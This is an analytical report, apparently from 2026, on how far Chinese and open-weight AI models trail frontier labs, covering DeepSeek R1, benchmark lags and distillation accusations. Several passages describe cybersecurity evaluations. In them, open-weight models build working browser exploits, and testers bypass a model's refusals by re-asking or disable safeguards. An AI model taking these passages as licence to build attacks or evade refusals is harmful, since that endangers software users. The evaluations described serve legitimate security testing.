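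DeepSeek removed training texts that overlapped with the benchmarks, but acknowledged that its filter would miss paraphrased questions. The 2025 AIME was a fairer check because its questions appeared after R1's training. R1 solved 11.3 of 15 on average, and o1 solved 12.0. R1's mathematical ability was evidently real, though o1 may have kept a slight edge.

The reinforcement learning was quick and cheap. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Including the chip time for preparing training examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This well-known figure covers only the last stage of the work. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) put the additional cost of the base model at about $6 million, some twenty times as much. The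 $294,000 also excludes salaries and preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho cited estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1's training compute and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1's, while warning that many claims about R1's cheapness are overstated. R1's figure is easy to check roughly. Training a language model takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, and DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion weights at a time, so its 14.8 trillion tokens would have required

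6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Most of R1's compute therefore went into its base model. Ho calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". It is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that reinforcement learning added relatively little compute. If both assumptions hold, the tenfold difference comes mainly from the base models and provides almost no evidence about which company's reasoning training was more efficient.

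Ho also argued that a follower who instantly understood a leader's innovation would still need time to train a new model, giving three months as an example. Reasoning was an exception because labs could add it to a base model they already had. The two main runs behind R1 took 278 hours, less than twelve days. DeepSeek used the other months between o1-preview and R1 partly to finish DeepSeek-V3, which it released only in December 2024, and presumably also for a lot of experimentation.

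### Two months, four months or most of a year

DeepSeek took 69 days to reproduce o1-preview, if matching it in mathematics is enough to count. The forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, written the day R1-Lite-Preview appeared, described the model as stronger than o1-preview at mathematics, similar at coding and weaker at other tasks. QwQ-32B-Preview was just as uneven. It scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's comparison, against the 44.6% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview, but only 54.5% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where o1-preview scored 73.3%. Rivals had made the method work within about two months, but they had not matched o1-preview across tasks.

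DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, which gives the usual estimate of four months, but R1 was far better than o1-preview at mathematics. Measured from the December version of o1 that DeepSeek used for comparison, the gap was 34 days. That estimate is too short, because OpenAI had described the method and published the full o1's scores in September. Compared with those scores, R1 was ahead on AIME 2024 (79.8% to 74.4%) but behind on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond (71.5% to 77.3%), where it also scored below o1-preview. R1-Zero had scored 75.8% on GPQA-Diamond, so the later stages of training seem to have reduced R1's ability in science.

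On the composite score of Cloutier and colleagues, R1 was 12.1 points below o1-preview, the first closed reasoning model, when it was released. An updated version, R1-0528, closed the gap on 28 May 2025, 258 days (eight and a half months) after o1-preview. The benchmarks for this period included AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult specialist questions, so a high score required broad knowledge as well as mathematical skill. Cloutier and colleagues also wrote that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". DeepSeek itself reported that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator and was hardly better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, which makes this claim easier to believe.

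An even longer estimate comes from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, did not catch up with o1 on these tasks, and neither did R1-0528 or the open-weight models that followed it during the summer. The gap was still open eleven months after o1-preview. The benchmark has only 19 tasks, and the post calls its conclusions tentative, but unfamiliar tasks are harder to prepare for than a well-known mathematics exam.

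The two longest figures apply only to open-weight models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model released in March 2025, was already pushing the reasoning frontier further, so OpenAI's strongest competitor did not need eight and a half months. If secrecy is meant to keep a method from rivals, the early dates matter most, and at least two Chinese labs had a working version by November 2024. If it is meant to keep a lead in what models can do, the more relevant measure is OpenAI's capability lead over DeepSeek, which lasted twice as long as the four-month figure, and longer on some tasks.

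### Reproductions on small budgets

R1's weights and paper made the next round of reproduction much cheaper. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero, which applied the R1-Zero recipe to a model with 3 billion weights. The group trained the model on Countdown, a simple arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and the model began to check and revise its attempts. The group put the cost at under $30. It had reproduced the emergence of this behaviour through trial and error, but its model had learned little beyond the game.

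A week later, a team led by Stanford researchers took a different approach with s1, using no reinforcement learning. The team collected 1,000 questions with chains of thought from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and trained a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model to imitate them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, better than o1-preview but well short of R1. The project showed that distilling reasoning from a model that already has it can take little data and compute.

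Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of AI models, started Open-R1 to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. The project used R1 to generate a large public set of mathematical solutions and trained small models on data of this kind. It did not repeat the reinforcement learning at R1's full size.

All of these projects needed a capable base model that somebody else had paid for, and s1 and Open-R1 also needed a finished reasoning model to learn from. Guo and colleagues measured how much learning from a finished model helps. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a 32-billion-weight model brought its score on AIME 2024 to 47.0%, while training the same model on R1's solutions brought it to 72.6%. For a small developer, imitating a strong reasoning model was far more effective than repeating the process that had created it.

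Imitation also transferred some abilities much better than others. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, about three times GPT-4o's score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored only 33.8%, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

Larger companies could do better. On 5 March 2025, 44 days after R1, Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B and claimed that it performed comparably to R1 (Willison 2025, *QwQ-32B*). QwQ-32B has 32 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion, of which it uses 37 billion at a time. The team had been working on reasoning models since at least the previous autumn, so DeepSeek's paper does not fully explain the speed.

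### Did DeepSeek work it out independently?

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees during peer review of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web and would have absorbed any AI-generated text there. In the published paper, DeepSeek wrote that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly gained some of their knowledge.

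The dates limit how much this can explain. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for the base model's knowledge, two months before o1-preview appeared. If that is right, the OpenAI answers on those web pages came from older models such as GPT-4o, which solved 9.3% of AIME 2024, and could not have contained o1's reasoning. They may well have improved DeepSeek's base model, and a better base model produces more good attempts for reinforcement learning to reward.

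R1-Zero is the strongest evidence in DeepSeek's favor. DeepSeek says the model went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no training on sample solutions in between, and still reached 77.9%. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that DeepSeek's rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' replication attempts had shown that the recipe was good enough without them.

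DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders must take part of its account on trust. Its denial concerns reasoning examples and leaves open whether OpenAI's models contributed to the roughly 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other ordinary tasks that DeepSeek used to finish training R1. Even if they did, that would explain R1's conversational style better than its mathematical ability. Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the referees, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review, so that others could verify and improve the algorithms.

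Much of the method was public before o1. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when asked to think step by step, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as in one sense an extension of that technique. DeepSeek had published GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI had also left clues to its direction, including a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution and the hiring of the reasoning researcher Noam Brown. They write that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on improving a model's answers by using more compute to generate them.

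DeepSeek therefore probably did not need o1's outputs or a stolen recipe to build R1. It is harder to say whether it needed o1 as proof that the approach worked. DeepSeek already had the algorithm and was working on mathematical reasoning, and it released a preview only 69 days after o1-preview, which suggests that some of the work was under way before 12 September. If so, the four months between o1-preview and R1 partly reflect how far DeepSeek trailed OpenAI on work both were already doing, and a lab that started from nothing on the day of the announcement would have taken longer. Secrecy at OpenAI could have delayed such a lab more than it could have delayed DeepSeek.

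## How far behind are rivals in 2026?

In 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models were usually four to eight months behind the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic were only weeks apart, while some other American labs were at least as far behind as the Chinese labs.

### American labs against each other

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has led for as long. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

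The seven-week figure is calculated by model, and a company's new model can overtake its previous one, so the figure doesn't measure how long a rival needs to catch up. In Epoch AI's scores to June 2026, OpenAI took the lead from Google's Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. It then kept the lead for at least six months by replacing its leading model three times.

Leads also became shorter because labs released models more often. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the current era of AI agents, down from every 120 days in the era of reasoning models and every 213 days before that.

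Some changes in the lead are too small to mean much. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 156.6, which meant it had led for two weeks in February and March. In June, Epoch gave it 155.1, below the scores of two models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two weeks before Gemini, so by the June scores it had never led. The uncertainty ranges of all three models overlap almost entirely.

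Each lab's lag can be calculated from the same scores, counting from the day a rival's model first scored higher. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (161.0 points) on 9 June, 47 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3). The 0.3-point difference is negligible, and Anthropic may not have trailed at all, because scaling01 estimated its Mythos Preview, launched in April, at 161. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was two weeks behind when it came out in February. By mid-June Google was four months behind, because Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, scored no higher than 3.1 Pro.

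Meta's lag changed far more. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored about 133 points, a level the frontier had passed in September 2024. Meta was therefore almost 19 months behind by April 2026, when its release of Muse Spark cut the lag to four months.

xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, also from April 2026, scored 148.9, about a point less than GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June with a score of 152.7. An American lab is not always ahead of a Chinese one, and the American lead on the ECI rests on three companies at most.

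### Chinese labs

Every model that led the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over this period, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch measured the lag day by day, as in its 2026 study of open-weight models, but treated scores within one point as equal. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

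At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight and a half months old. Several did in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, scored 153.2, just below the 153.4 of Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and lagged by four to six months, depending on how scaling01 dated its American equivalent.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months.

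In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had been the best Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. How it compared with American models depended heavily on the task. It solved 56% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, while Claude Opus 4, an American model released five and a half months earlier, solved 67%. On the competition mathematics problems in OTIS-AIME 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84% and Opus 4 scored 67%.

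In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. In July, it estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall, level with GPT-5.2, and four months behind in cybersecurity, level with Claude Opus 4.6.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Its score was no better than V4 Pro's 44%, and CAISI found it significantly lower than that of Opus 4.6, a model more than four months old.

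A four-month lag in cybersecurity can also mean a large capability gap. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the benchmark's goals, Opus 4.8 reached 38%, and Mythos Preview reached 57%. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview two months before GLM-5.2 came out. CAISI had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so their scores are higher than ordinary users could get.

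CAISI has a stake in the outcome. Its duties include advancing American leadership in AI, and when it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". But testers working for the British government reached a similar result on GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills, so national bias is unlikely to explain that part of CAISI's assessment.

### Open-weight models

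Almost all of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, but this wasn't the case earlier. In summer 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the ECI until OpenAI released o1-mini (a smaller companion to o1-preview) that September. Such episodes helped keep the average lag low. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three and a half months since 2023, with a 90% range of about one to five months. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, or six by the stricter definition of catching up.

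The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cybersecurity. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

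The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole computer network. The network described in most detail has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cybersecurity even when new.

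AISI gave less weight to the network attacks because it had few of them, and it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. It also thought its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models, which it had not tuned for the tests. But a longer lag on longer tasks fits CAISI's software results, where GLM-5.2 did well on short repairs and badly at rebuilding whole programs in another language.

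Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, and its scores suggested no lag in finding known security flaws. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of that skill, higher than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* asked whether the results were real, given the model's small size, and said the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been building these models for longer than almost anyone.

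Independent testing found a longer lag. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of the index, and matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A model can trail on the index and still do well on one or two benchmarks, because the index combines several. Z.ai may also have tested the American models with their public safeguards on, so some of those models' failures could have been refusals.

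A model six or seven months behind the frontier is still highly capable. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The model did this for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

Open-weight models gain capabilities later, but they are cheaper to run, and their developers can't control them after release. AISI calculated that a full-length run of a network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The models' safeguards barely hindered its tests. When V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have anything comparable.

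### Why the estimates differ

| Published | Estimate by | Followers | Tasks and method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI since 2023, averaged over levels of capability; a statistical tie counts as caught up | 3.5 |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models | ECI since 2023, averaged over days; a score within one point counts as equal | 7 (range 4–14) |
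| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five areas; difference in release dates | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI from January to May 2026, averaged over days | 4 (statistical tie) or 6 (higher score) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four areas; difference in release dates | 6 overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 70 short cybersecurity tasks; difference in release dates | 4–5 |
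| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks; difference in release dates | Almost 7 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Four benchmarks for AI agents; time taken to pass a chosen closed model | 4.8 and 6 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 |

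The two estimates that disagree most both come from Epoch AI. Both used the ECI and covered nearly the same years, but one found that Chinese models lagged by seven months and the other found that open-weight models lagged by half that. The difference is partly due to Llama 3.1-405B, an American open-weight model that closed the open-weight gap in 2024 but didn't affect the Chinese one. The rest is probably due to how each estimate defined catching up. The open-weight estimate counted a statistical tie, which can allow a deficit of several points when scores are uncertain, while the Chinese estimate allowed a deficit of only one point.

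The estimated lag also depends on which rival model is measured. The longest 2026 estimate, eight months, is for V4 Pro, but Kimi K2.6 was slightly ahead of V4 Pro on the ECI. The CAISI and AISI figures are also lags on release day, which tend to be shorter than lags averaged over many days.

Most of the remaining variation comes from differences between tasks. Chinese models have roughly caught up in competition mathematics, where scores are already close to the maximum. They are about four months behind on short cybersecurity problems, and six or seven months behind on long attacks and on the furniture test, which few developers are likely to have trained for. Six months is a fair summary of the approximate lag in general capability in 2026, but it is probably too low for long, unfamiliar tasks.

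### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim that the lag is shrinking. They count three eras so far and find that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Their scores are averages over each era's benchmarks, with the best result in the era set to 100, so scores from different eras cannot be compared.

| Era | Closed model to match | Open-weight model that matched it | Months |
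|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 (86) | 17–20 |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 (78) | 8.5 |
| Agents, from 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 (56.3) | 4.8 |
| Agents, from 2025 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 (72.4) | 6 |

The first figure depends on when GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a version of GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and sold developers access to GPT-3.5 Turbo from March 2023. Counting from March 2023 gives 17 months and an almost exact halving. Open-weight models had also started far behind, since Meta's Llama 2-70B scored only 39.9 in 2023.

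Three data points can fit many trends, and these three depend on which closed model starts each era. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the chosen benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues started the agent era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. If they had started it with GPT-5.2, the time would have fallen from eight and a half months to six, a reduction of less than a third.

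The early era also had a faster case. Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 (94.1) as having matched GPT-4o (95.5) in December 2024, seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release and a month less than open-weight models took to match o1-preview. The lag evidently fell between 2023 and 2024, when Meta and then the Chinese labs began to train large models seriously. There is little evidence that it kept halving after that.

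ECI scores show no steady trend in the lag since then. In July 2025, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, came out 3.3 months after the first American model with a higher score. The lag grew to 7.5 months with DeepSeek V3.2 that December, then fell to 5.0 months with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and 4.4 months with Kimi K3 in July. China therefore appears to be catching up quickly if the comparison starts in December 2025, but slipping back if it starts in July 2025. A change of half a point in some of these scores would move the lag by a month or more.

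Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three and a half months to four, but this is also weak evidence of a widening gap. Epoch AI changed its averaging method between the two studies, and four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, but its tests changed too, so it is similarly unclear whether the gap narrowed.

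AISI provides the best like-for-like evidence that the lag is shrinking. It used only 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare models over time. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind in its internal tests, and the two it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, accepted that the gap had shrunk but thought the weaker results on network attacks fitted a wider pattern in which open-weight models look strong but generalise less well. He suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to its benchmarks in a way that harmed some of its other abilities.

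In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert argued that the gap was holding steady at about six months. Lambert is a prominent advocate of open-weight models, so he has no obvious motive to play down their progress. In his account, a new open-weight model appears every four to six months and prompts renewed claims that the gap has never been smaller. He also argued that leading American labs know better which capabilities matter in practice, and that public benchmarks are slow to include them.

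Lambert was surprised that the gap had not grown, given how much more the leading American companies can spend on research, data and computing. He expected open-weight models to stay closest in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can check the answers. He thought they would most likely lag six to nine months behind the frontier as a whole.

Cloutier and colleagues' trend instead implies that open-weight models would match the first closed model of the next era in about two and a half months. The jump in cybersecurity skill with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is an early test. AISI had warned that its four-to-seven-month lag did not predict how soon open-weight models would reproduce that jump, because the models they had caught up with were older. When Epoch AI published its October estimate, GPT-5.5 was almost six months old, and the best open-weight model had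 still not matched it in cybersecurity.

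## By what routes do rivals catch up?

A lab six months behind the frontier learns from the leader's announcements that a capability is possible, reads the leader's papers, hires its people, trains on its models' outputs and may steal its files. It also does its own research, which gets easier as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Classification would restrict some of these routes far more than others, so its effect depends on which ones rivals use.

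### Learning that something is possible

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks AI has "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab's breakthrough prompts others to put people and money into matching it. The name comes from 1954, when Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May and John Landy beat his time in June. Rival labs hear about a breakthrough within a day, so nearly all of the delay is the time they need to match it.

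One of Ho's examples is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's 3D shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind showed the results in late 2020, and a small academic team came close to reproducing them within about seven months. The team knew the broad design, including which general types of network DeepMind had combined, but not the exact architecture, the formulas that scored errors during training, or DeepMind's other training innovations. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold.

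RoseTTAFold was good but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, it scored 80.3% (Ho's reading from a chart), compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimated that RoseTTAFold had used about half as much compute, so a larger training run might have closed some of the gap.

The academics and the labs that followed o1 had more to go on than the knowledge that something worked, so neither case shows how fast a rival could move with that knowledge alone. Ho also reports a rumour, which he finds plausible, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until 165 days after o1-preview, so if the rumour is true, most of that time went into something other than working out the method.

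A government could close this route only by keeping the product off the market. Classifying the outline of the method would be less drastic and would leave imitators with more to work out.

### Papers, open weights and reverse engineering

Published research gives rivals the method as well as the goal, but the method can take a long time to appear in a large model. Lambert traced one example in Interconnects. In most language models, a step called attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, which instead keep a running summary of fixed size. Moonshot used a similar design in Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Alibaba's latest models had switched to a related one. The idea took about a year and a half to go from a paper to a model near the frontier.

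That is three times the usual lag, so followers cannot be keeping up through papers alone. Academics also did much of the work on this idea, so classifying research inside the leading American companies would not have kept it from Moonshot.

Open weights are a faster route because anyone who downloads them can see the model's architecture and start building on it the same day, as the groups that adapted R1 did. Leaders can also build on open models. Ho points out that large AI companies still follow the academic literature and can copy methods from labs with less compute, especially if those labs publish their models. DeepSeek's GRPO, for example, was as available to OpenAI as to Alibaba. A shared improvement therefore helps followers reach a level of capability that leaders have already reached, but it also helps leaders advance the frontier.

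Rivals can learn something about a closed model by studying how it behaves. Ho inferred from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Such reverse engineering yields rough facts about a product but little about how to train it.

Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from each other's research. In one estimate that Ho cites, a company's market value rises by 2–3% when other companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Ho acknowledges that market value is a poor proxy for AI capability, but doubts that gains of this size could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute.

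Classification could stop the covered labs from publishing, though they already publish little about their best models. It would not affect Chinese papers, weights already online or new Chinese open-weight models.

### Staff, suppliers and conversation

An employee who changes jobs can bring knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed and which details made a large training run stable. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed that leading developers had become reluctant to share even basic details of their models, and concluded that efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who switch companies. They did not measure how quickly this happens, and good data would be hard to collect because neither employer has a reason to disclose what a new hire brought.

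Researchers probably carry more knowledge between American labs than from American labs to Chinese ones. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Movement between nearby labs may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic are only weeks apart in capabilities, although both also have a great deal of compute.

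Conversation is even harder to measure. Lambert visited Moonshot in spring 2026 and joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s (Nvidia AI chips) to work with. Moonshot's researchers were shocked. If their surprise was genuine, they had not gotten even a rough idea from San Francisco gossip of how their main competitor worked.

Suppliers may increasingly help rivals catch up. Leading labs spend heavily on training data and on practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, Lambert and Florian Brand recalled that Chinese labs had seemed to buy little of this in April. By July they were hearing of new Chinese data companies. Brand suggested that followers could later buy the same material as the leaders, perhaps at a discount. He also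 warned against taking everything the Chinese labs had told them at face value.

Classification is better suited to closing this route than any other except theft, since it can bind suppliers as well as staff. But if few people move from leading American labs to China, closing it would delay Chinese labs less than other American labs.

### The distillation accusations

Rivals can use distillation to copy a model's skills without learning how its developer produced them. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

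| Lab | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the labs had gone through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic blocked an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

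Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also competes with these labs and used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

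OpenAI and Google also said in February that they were victims of distillation, according to Lawfare, with Google citing an attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distillation involving 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges that it attributed to Chinese developers, according to a Reuters story published in French by Boursorama (*Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*). Some of the increase may come from better detection.

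On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA backed the accusations. They said six companies (the three in Anthropic's first report plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

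China's Commerce Ministry called the charges "groundless" and a case of double standards, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies distilled American models but argued that distillation was common in both countries. Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to changes in its architecture.

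The ministry's blanket denial is hard to believe. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found researchers and companies using American models to create training material, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents show that the practice is widespread in China, but not how much it contributed to any particular flagship model.

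### How much does distillation help?

DeepSeek's own experiments give one measure of how much a model can learn from another's outputs. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's solutions, and Ho compared the results by the number of weights each model uses at a time:

| Model | Weights in use | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
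| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B, trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B, trained on R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B, trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B, trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH-500 but only 69% as high on the science questions. Ho found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA-Diamond and a hundred or more on MATH. (Pre-training is a model's initial, general training.) A lab that cared only about school mathematics could therefore use far less compute.

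For broad ability, he estimated that distillation gives a several-fold saving, though he called his evidence shoddy. One example was Olmo 3, an American open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another example was GPT-5 mini, which appears to be several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

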